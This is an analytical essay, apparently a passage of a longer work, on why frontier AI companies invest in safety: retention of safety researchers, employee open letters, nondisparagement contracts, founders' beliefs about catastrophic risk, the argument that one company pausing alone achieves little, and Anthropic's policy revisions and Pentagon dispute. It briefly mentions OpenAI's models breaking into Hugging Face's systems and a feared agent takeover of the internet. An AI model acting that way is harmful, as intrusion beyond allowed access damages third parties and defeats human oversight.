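Suppose a company's profit is 10a − a²/2, in millions of dollars, where a is the number of units of the activity, and each unit does $6 million of harm to the public. With self-interested workers, the company chooses 10 units and makes $50 million. With responsible workers and ρ at 0.5, it chooses 8. That cuts its profit by $2 million before the saving on pay, but the workers accept $5 million less in pay, so the company gains $3 million overall. The best amount for society is 4 units, so the workers have moved the company a third of the way there.

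If regulators limited the activity to 8 units or fewer, a company would behave the same whichever workers it hired, and responsible workers would have no reason to accept less pay. This motive should therefore matter more when regulation weakens, as it did in the United States in 2025.

The model also implies that a company can gain by lobbying for weak rules and then behaving better than they require. Responsible workers give up more pay when they believe the company would do a lot of harm without them, and weak regulation makes that belief more plausible. With ρ at 0.5, the company follows this strategy once officials give more than two-thirds of the weight in their decisions to political contributions and the rest to voters.

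De Bettignies and Robinson cite a study by Nyborg and Zhang as evidence that such pay discounts exist. It found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% less than those with a poor one, or about 24% less after adjusting for industry and the make-up of the workforce. Other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap. Frontier AI researchers are very well paid, but the theory only requires that they accept less than a careless company would have to offer them.

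### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

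John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also left, moving to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

These departures count against the idea that fear of losing staff sustains research on catastrophic risk. The researchers cared about the risk, could see what the company was failing to provide and had a safer employer to join, yet OpenAI did not restore the team. It also kept growing quickly, so it evidently had little trouble hiring other people. OpenAI did set up a board safety committee in the same month, and it strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. But building a filter for dangerous biology questions does not require specialists in superhuman AI, and the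 kind of research Leike's team did was harder to replace.

### Where researchers moved in 2025

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses public career profiles, published retention figures in May 2025. Among employees hired at least two years earlier, 80% of Anthropic's had stayed for two years, compared with 78% of Google DeepMind's, 67% of OpenAI's and 64% of Meta's. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

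Anthropic had the best safety grades, so its advantage fits the theory. But Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff despite much lower grades. Career profiles show where people went but not why, and because Anthropic was growing fast, it could also offer recruits more responsibility and shares that were rising in value.

Contracts can also help companies keep researchers. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had agreements that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not enforce such agreements, so researchers there can move to a competitor more easily.

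### Meta's offers

Meta's recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025 tested how much money it takes to outweigh a poor safety record. Six months earlier, the company had received an F in the Future of Life Institute's first safety index. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, but the press reported several pay packages at least that large, spread over some years.

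Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named 11 recruits in an internal memo at the end of June. Seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Anthropic was smaller, so it had fewer people to lose, and 11 recruits are too few to show much about either workforce.

Dario Amodei said in July 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, and that Anthropic had refused to match individual offers because doing so would be unfair to other staff. These refusals are weaker evidence of a shared mission because employees with shares also had good financial reasons to stay. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March that year and $183 billion in September.

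OpenAI responded in August by giving many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. This was the cheaper option in the example above, in which a company keeps its staff by paying them more and leaves its safety work unchanged. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to compete with Meta by promising more safety research, although Meta's record would have made that an obvious approach.

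### Resignations from Anthropic in 2026

Researchers who are unhappy with Anthropic's safety work have fewer places to go, because no frontier company has a better safety record. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and warned in his letter that "the world is in peril". On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years working on the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought people were underestimating what AI could do.

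Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He still considered its safety work sincere, but thought it was hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. His case suggests that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit, and brings in people who will hold the company to it. Because he left AI altogether, no rival gained a researcher, so his departure hurt Anthropic less commercially than Leike's move hurt OpenAI.

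Hirschman observed that people who leave spectacularly come closer to voice than those who leave quietly. Coxon resigned publicly a few weeks before Anthropic was due to publish its prospectus. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low.

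Few companies would let a senior employee write this just before a share sale. Anthropic's tolerance may help it keep researchers like Hubinger, who can warn the public without giving up their jobs. But allowing such warnings is easier than changing course. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. Most of its researchers stayed, perhaps because they thought a pause by one company would achieve little.

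### When staff make demands of their employer

Employees have sometimes changed a company's conduct by protesting. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

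The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 prompted a similar campaign. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees urged their two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. OpenAI still made its own agreement with the Pentagon, then added stronger wording against domestic surveillance within days. The staff may have helped win that change, but many OpenAI users were also angry about the agreement.

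Both campaigns were about military use of AI, which employees and the public easily understand. It would be harder to rally people against cuts to a programme that tests whether models deceive their developers, especially if only one team knew about the cuts.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that soon had 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI could begin to automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to slow such development if necessary.

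The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many of them did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later. They believed competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Outside experts told Nolan that companies would need a neutral way to check that their rivals were slowing down too.

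The need to keep and recruit researchers therefore gives a company little reason to hold back on its own. If researchers believe that a company that stopped alone would just fall behind, they have no reason to punish their employer for refusing to stop. They might still punish it for neglecting safety research, or for opposing an agreement among all the companies. Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further than the statement and wrote that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

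The statement is also weak evidence of pressure on management, because management supported it. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees and executives may have had the same fears after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier.

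Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the mildly worded statement was "softpedaling" the danger of extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz agrees with some of this criticism but argues that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

The newsletter also includes a count by Andrew Trask of how many people had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with the number of staff on LinkedIn:

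| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The companies rank in the same order as in the safety index. Mowshowitz found xAI, which has the lowest safety score of the five frontier companies, conspicuously absent. One would expect this pattern if concerned staff sustain safety effort, but careful companies also attract concerned staff. Employees may also sign more readily when their chief executive has signed. The percentages are rough because they include sales staff and recruiters as well as researchers, and some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind.

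The signatories included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Joel Pobar, who had moved to Meta from Anthropic. Both were among the 11 recruits in Zuckerberg's memo. Evidently, researchers who are concerned about risk sometimes take jobs at companies with poor safety records. Pay, computing power or the chance to lead a team may have mattered more to Zhao and Pobar than Meta's record, or they may have hoped to improve it.

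It is hard to credit the statement with any particular change. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for mandatory rules. By then the statement had more than 1,300 signatures. OpenAI slowed its development two weeks later, but gave other reasons. The Joint Commitment in September covered companies' own controls, not the international tools the employees had requested.

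### Contracts that keep staff quiet

Former employees can warn the public only if they can afford to. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had earned. Kokotajlo had refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

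Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that this leaves a gap, because many of the risks they worried about involved no illegal conduct. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. California's 2025 law on frontier AI now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

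Staff must trust an internal whistleblowing channel before they will use it. Outsiders can't judge such a channel without knowing its rules, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in its AI Safety Index to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

Many employees still prefer not to attach their names to even a mild statement. A plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 signatories on 28 July, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have been avoiding attention from strangers rather than their employers.

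### When the most concerned people leave

Hirschman argued that voice can be "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. In the safety programme example, suppose all five expected departures would come from 30 researchers who care strongly about safety. If 15 of them have already left and the company has replaced them with people who care less, it would lose only two or three researchers from a similar cut. The programme would then be worth about $50 million to the company instead of $100 million, so each wave of departures reduces what the company would lose from the next cut.

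Researchers who join a more careful company continue their safety work there. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic weakened safety research at OpenAI but strengthened it at Anthropic. Whether the world benefits from such a move depends partly on which company builds the most dangerous models. If the less careful company stays in the lead, the people best able to notice a problem may no longer work there.

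A worried researcher has a reason to stay if they expect someone less responsible to replace them. In the model by de Bettignies and Robinson, this expectation leads responsible workers to accept lower pay. But it can also keep people at a company that ignores them.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond best when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and less well when members can leave but would lose a lot by doing so. Many AI researchers are in that last position, because they can always get another job but may have to give up unvested shares or influence over the most advanced models.

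### Shares in the company's growth

Shares also give staff a reason to oppose safety work that slows the company down. A researcher who owns $20 million of stock would lose $1 million if a delay lowered the company's value by 5%.

OpenAI's employees showed how much power they had in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Many also admired Altman or thought the board had explained its decision badly. They used their threat to bring Altman back and did not demand more safety work.

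The effect of shares can reverse once employees can sell them. A researcher who has sold $20 million of stock can afford to resign on principle. Anthropic's stock market listing may therefore make its staff more willing to leave, but only after any restrictions on selling end.

### If AI does the research

Researchers may also lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reported. In the earlier example, if AI halved the cost of replacing a researcher to $10 million, the value of keeping the safety programme would also halve, to $50 million. A company with fewer researchers would also have fewer people who might notice a cut and object to it.

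For a while the opposite could happen. Suppose the company needs only 50 researchers, but each directs so many AI agents that replacing one costs $60 million. A cut that makes each researcher 5 percentage points more likely to leave would then cost the company $150 million on average. The researchers would keep this power as long as AI could run experiments but not choose which ones to run or interpret the results. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, staff would have little time left to use that power.

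## Founders who believe the risks are real

AI may weaken researchers' influence over their employers, but not the power of a founder who controls the company. If that founder believes advanced AI could kill a great many people, the company may pay for safety work even if no customer, court or employee demands it.

Sincere belief is a motive for safety effort if a leader would make the effort even when nobody saw or rewarded it. Public warnings alone don't show such belief, because they can also be marketing. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a slowdown in June 2026, days after it reportedly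 filed for a share sale at a valuation near $1 trillion. A company that only wanted publicity would warn often, spend little on reducing the danger, and stop warning once the warnings scared buyers away.

Sincere belief in the risks can also justify racing, since a founder may want a careful company to develop advanced AI before a careless one does. That founder would fund safety research but also faster development, which might create more risk than the research removes.

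If every rival offered to slow down together, with reliable checks against cheating, founders' responses would show which of them mean what they say about the risks. A founder who fears the technology would probably accept, and so would one who races only because others do. One who mainly wants to win or to sell would probably look for objections. Nobody has yet been able to make such an offer.

### What the founders said, and when

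A warning that a founder gave before having anything to sell cannot have been advertising for a product.

| Founder | Before the company had a product | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic, founded 2021) | June 2016: co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda on accidents | October 2023: put the chance of a disaster on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25% |
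| Sam Altman (OpenAI, founded December 2015) | February 2015: wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | May 2023: asked senators for an agency to license powerful models. May 2025: told them that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead |
| Demis Hassabis (DeepMind, founded 2010) | January 2014: sold DeepMind to Google on condition that Google set up an ethics board and kept the technology out of military use | January 2026: said he would support a pause if every company and country joined |
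| Elon Musk (xAI, founded 2023) | August 2014: called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | July 2025: said at the launch of Grok 4 that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it |

The early statements make it hard to argue that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. They are weaker evidence of what the founders would sacrifice. Altman gave up nothing by writing a blog post in 2015, and worry about AI helped OpenAI attract donors and researchers.

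In May 2015 Altman wrote privately to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was looking for Musk's support, but he was not writing for the public, which makes the email more revealing than a public statement. His concern about AI seems to have been real, and it was a reason to race from the beginning.

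A founder's early warnings do not predict a company's safety effort well. Musk warned before Altman did and has controlled xAI since he founded it, yet xAI came last of the five frontier companies in the July 2026 safety index. Mark Zuckerberg called people who promote doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and Meta came fourth, though the two companies' scores are only roughly comparable.

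Altman's two Senate appearances fit the regulatory-threat account better than they fit a steady belief in the risks. He asked for licensing in 2023, when Congress seemed interested in new rules, and warned against something similar in 2025, when Washington had turned against them. He may, however, have changed his mind about the risk in between.

### Why a believer might not stop alone

A founder can fear catastrophe and still refuse to stop developing AI, because rivals may carry on with the same work. This is the replacement argument. Suppose a company's work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If the company stops but its rivals restore 90% of that risk, the chance falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

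Let d be the risk that stopping would remove, s the share of it that rivals would restore, v what the leader would give up to remove one percentage point of risk, and C the cost of stopping. The leader stops alone if

v × d × (1 − s) ≥ C

Suppose a company's leader would sacrifice $20 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and stopping would cost the company $10 billion. Without rivals, stopping would remove one point of risk, so the leader would stop. If rivals restored 90% of that risk, stopping would be worth only $2 billion to the leader, who would carry on. The leader would stop only if rivals restored no more than half of it.

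If five such companies stopped together, no rival would restore the risk they removed, and it would fall by 5 points. A leader with the same values would value that reduction at $100 billion, ten times the cost of stopping. Founders who sincerely believe in the risk can therefore be expected to hold back if their rivals do too. They can also be expected to issue public warnings, which may influence governments and rivals, and to do safety research, which rivals can copy but have no reason to undo.

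Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a company can deliberately get others to copy its safety practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to show that they fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts researchers. His larger objection is that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence, which its best safety practices don't justify if they are still far from adequate.

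Supporters of the replacement argument add that a company that stops also loses its influence. In *Three Points on AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford expensive precautions. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. In the example, if a careful company could lower its rivals' risk by 0.3 points by staying at the frontier, the total risk would rise by 0.2 points if that company alone stopped.

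That calculation leaves out what a pause might persuade others to do, an objection that the LessWrong essay *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* makes to Anthropic's position. If a pause by one company had even a 4% chance of making the other four stop, the expected gain would outweigh the 0.2 points.

A company could also try a pause without committing to stay out. Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. If such a trial did a tenth as much damage as leaving for good, a 0.4% chance of success would justify it. Irving also doubts that conditional promises are easier to obtain than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing, and companies seldom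 act on such evidence.

Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who that autumn had criticised a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. If it doesn't, he wants careful companies to be ahead when AI becomes truly dangerous, so they can use their lead to make it safe. Mowshowitz accepts that the world should prepare for failure, but thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

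In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this plan is almost equivalent to openly nationalist calls to win the race. He asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. Five founders could each believe they are the most careful, and all five would then race, although at most one of them would be right.

### Whether anyone can test for belief

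If founders' belief in the risks can explain both stopping AI development and racing ahead with it, the belief doesn't seem to help predict which a company will do. Anthropic's position is open to this objection. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot observe that belief, so they could never show that the company had broken its word.

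Sacrifices for safety are still useful evidence that a founder believes the risks are real, because the argument that rivals would replace any company that held back excuses only some kinds of inaction. It doesn't justify neglecting safety research, and it weakens as a company's lead grows, since rivals who are a year behind cannot quickly recreate the same risk. A founder who believes the risks are real and has a long lead should therefore slow down, and failing to do so would be hard to defend.

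No company has been far enough ahead for a clear test. Amodei puts the gap between American frontier companies at no more than a few months most of the time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then.

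Three of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 come closer to testing whether its founders believe the risks are real, because in each the company either gave up something valuable or declined to.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote always allowed exceptions. The first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and OpenAI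 later adopted a similar clause.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the language that implied a pause. It promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever rivals did. Stronger measures, such as security that could keep out government-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will now start with weaker safeguards and add to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas the old policy called for starting with strong safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals had none.

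In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if these pose significant extra risk. A separate roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to try seriously to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost.

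The company's main reason for revising its policy was that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger huge expense or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

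Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they expected the change to make the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which a company calls the risk too high and then defends the release would attract much less attention. They argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it needs regulation to solve the problem.

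Sincere belief, under the replacement argument, predicts the revision, but the regulatory-threat account predicts it equally well. When strict rules for everyone look likely, a promise to pause puts a company at little disadvantage, because its rivals will soon face the same limits. The disadvantage grows once that prospect fades, and Anthropic dropped its promise at such a time. The new reports are slight evidence of sincere belief, since a company that cared only about regulation had little reason to promise more disclosure. Even this is uncertain, because California and the EU already expected companies to give officials much of the same information.

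### The limits Anthropic kept

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up two other restrictions, which barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and accepted most military uses of its models. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

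On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that worked for the Pentagon.

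Anthropic sued in two courts and won temporary relief in one. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

This restraint was expensive, although it limited how customers could use a model and did not delay any model. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company seeking an injunction has reason to give a high figure, but the lost contract alone was large. Amodei made his decision after Hegseth had spelled out the threat.

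Fear of safety regulation cannot explain the refusal, because the government punished the company for keeping its limits. The wish to keep business customers is also a poor explanation, since many of them had reason to worry about a supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon.

The company's brand is a better explanation, and Claude did reach the top of Apple's chart of free apps afterwards. But Amodei could foresee the punishment more easily than the public approval, and consumers brought in too little revenue to offset a heavy loss. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $14 billion in February. If a fifth of that came from consumers, their spending would have had to rise by about 70% to replace $2 billion of lost sales.

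Fear of losing staff is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic had recruited people who expected it to keep such limits, and some might have left if it had given in. If a leading researcher costs $20 million to replace, as in the earlier example, losing 100 would also have cost $2 billion. That risk could have justified the refusal even if Amodei had no strong feelings about surveillance.

Amodei's earlier statements suggest that he believed the risks were real. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named AI companies as another source of risk. He wrote this a month before the ultimatum, when it committed him to nothing. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons alone, which is closer to a worry about a faulty product.

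The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did little to keep AI out of military hands. A founder who weighed only the effect on risk might have signed to keep some influence. Amodei accepted the replacement argument as a reason not to pause, but not as a reason to take part in surveillance, perhaps because he thought that was wrong whatever others did. Critics who want Anthropic to stop building dangerous models make the same moral argument about its main business.

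*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but calls other decisions deeply disappointing. That is a fair description of the last week of February, when Anthropic lost government business by keeping one promise and abandoned another that might have caused it to fall behind its competitors.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

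Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was publicly asking for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, provided that the leading laboratories joined and could prove they had complied. The company gave few details.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed three steps:

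1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination could be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic promised only the first step alone. In October it began working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

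The sequel, published on 30 November, contained more that Anthropic would do without its rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the measures and notes that Amodei called them experiments, not permanent commitments:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety researchers may use it at once.
- Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January, to improve security and alignment.
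- Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following.
- Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Most of the rest of Amodei's plan depends on governments. He wants a law under which officials or licensed testers could block both a model's release and its further training. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) contrasts this with the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted for itself, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competition.

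Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, so that its successor takes 90 days to build instead of 180. If the developer waits 14 days before using the new model for research, and works at the old speed until then, the successor takes 97 days, or 8% longer. A 60-day wait makes it take 120 days, and a 90-day wait makes it take 135, or 50% longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, similarly calculates that if six more generations separate us from uncontrollable AI, waiting 14 days for each delays it by 84 days. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to stop, whatever competitors do.

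The delay to training looks like a bigger sacrifice. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. He insists that no security incident caused it. It appears to be the delay that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned in October, so investors already knew about at least part of it. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning the sequel came out. Other news may have moved them, but investors evidently did not expect the new measures to hurt profits much, which makes the measures weaker evidence of sacrifice.

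Amodei's rivals Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement with the first essay within hours, according to Trent, while Parekh records that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed and that Washington called the idea a hoax. The praise did not commit anyone to act, but two and a half weeks later five other companies came closest to responding in kind. In the Joint Commitment, they promised outside auditors or evaluators but did not adopt Amodei's condition that these outsiders have the same access as an employee.

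Sincere belief predicts most of what the essays contain, including the research, the warnings and the many conditions, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that commercial interest does too. Karpf thinks Amodei's fear is genuine but secondary to his ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Every proposal in the first essay would also benefit Anthropic, which already did much of what it wanted the law to require of others. Karpf expects evaluators who sit among well-paid Anthropic staff either to seek jobs at the company or to be outmatched by its staff.

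METR's early conduct is some evidence against that last fear. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published an embarrassing finding about the company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding also shows that two months of talk about pacing had not yet produced an obvious slowdown.

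The regulatory motive had meanwhile become stronger. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lotz describes growing calls for restrictions on AI, so Anthropic may have wanted to shape a law it expected anyway. Amodei's sequel includes some terms that a purely self-interested drafter would leave out, such as freedom for states to pass stricter rules and no protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. But a draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October would have overridden much of state law, as Mowshowitz noted. Either Amodei had changed his view within weeks or the company had been willing to give up the states' freedom as part of a compromise.

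### Whether belief outlasts its holders

A founder's belief sustains safety effort only while the founder is in charge and still holds it. Founders have tried to build their aims into the legal structure, ownership and management of their companies so that their successors would have to respect those aims.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety but barely constrains those who don't. Only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce it; the victims of an accident cannot. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of shareholders has been able to end a company's benefit status. xAI also began as a benefit corporation, in Nevada, but had quietly given up the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

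Anthropic has an additional safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company but can choose a majority of the board. By April 2026, directors they had chosen held most of the seats. Under the February policy, the trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from others. People with no financial stake therefore have a say when the replacement argument is most tempting.

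The trust has limits too. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent, and trustees who depend on the company for information may find it hard to challenge the chief executive. The trust also did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with that decision, in which case the trust still preserved the founders' judgement even though the promise was dropped.

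Founders can keep control through shares with extra votes. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta this way, so investors cannot force him out. This would let a founder who fears catastrophe miss a revenue target without being removed, but it protects a reckless founder equally well and does nothing to ensure a careful successor.

Founders can also reduce what they personally gain from moving fast. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If a delay lowers the value of a founder's shares by $1 billion, and the founder keeps that pledge, the founder loses $200 million and charities lose the rest. The pledge weakens greed as a reason to race, although a founder may still want more money to give away. A founder can also withdraw a pledge unless it is part of a binding contract.

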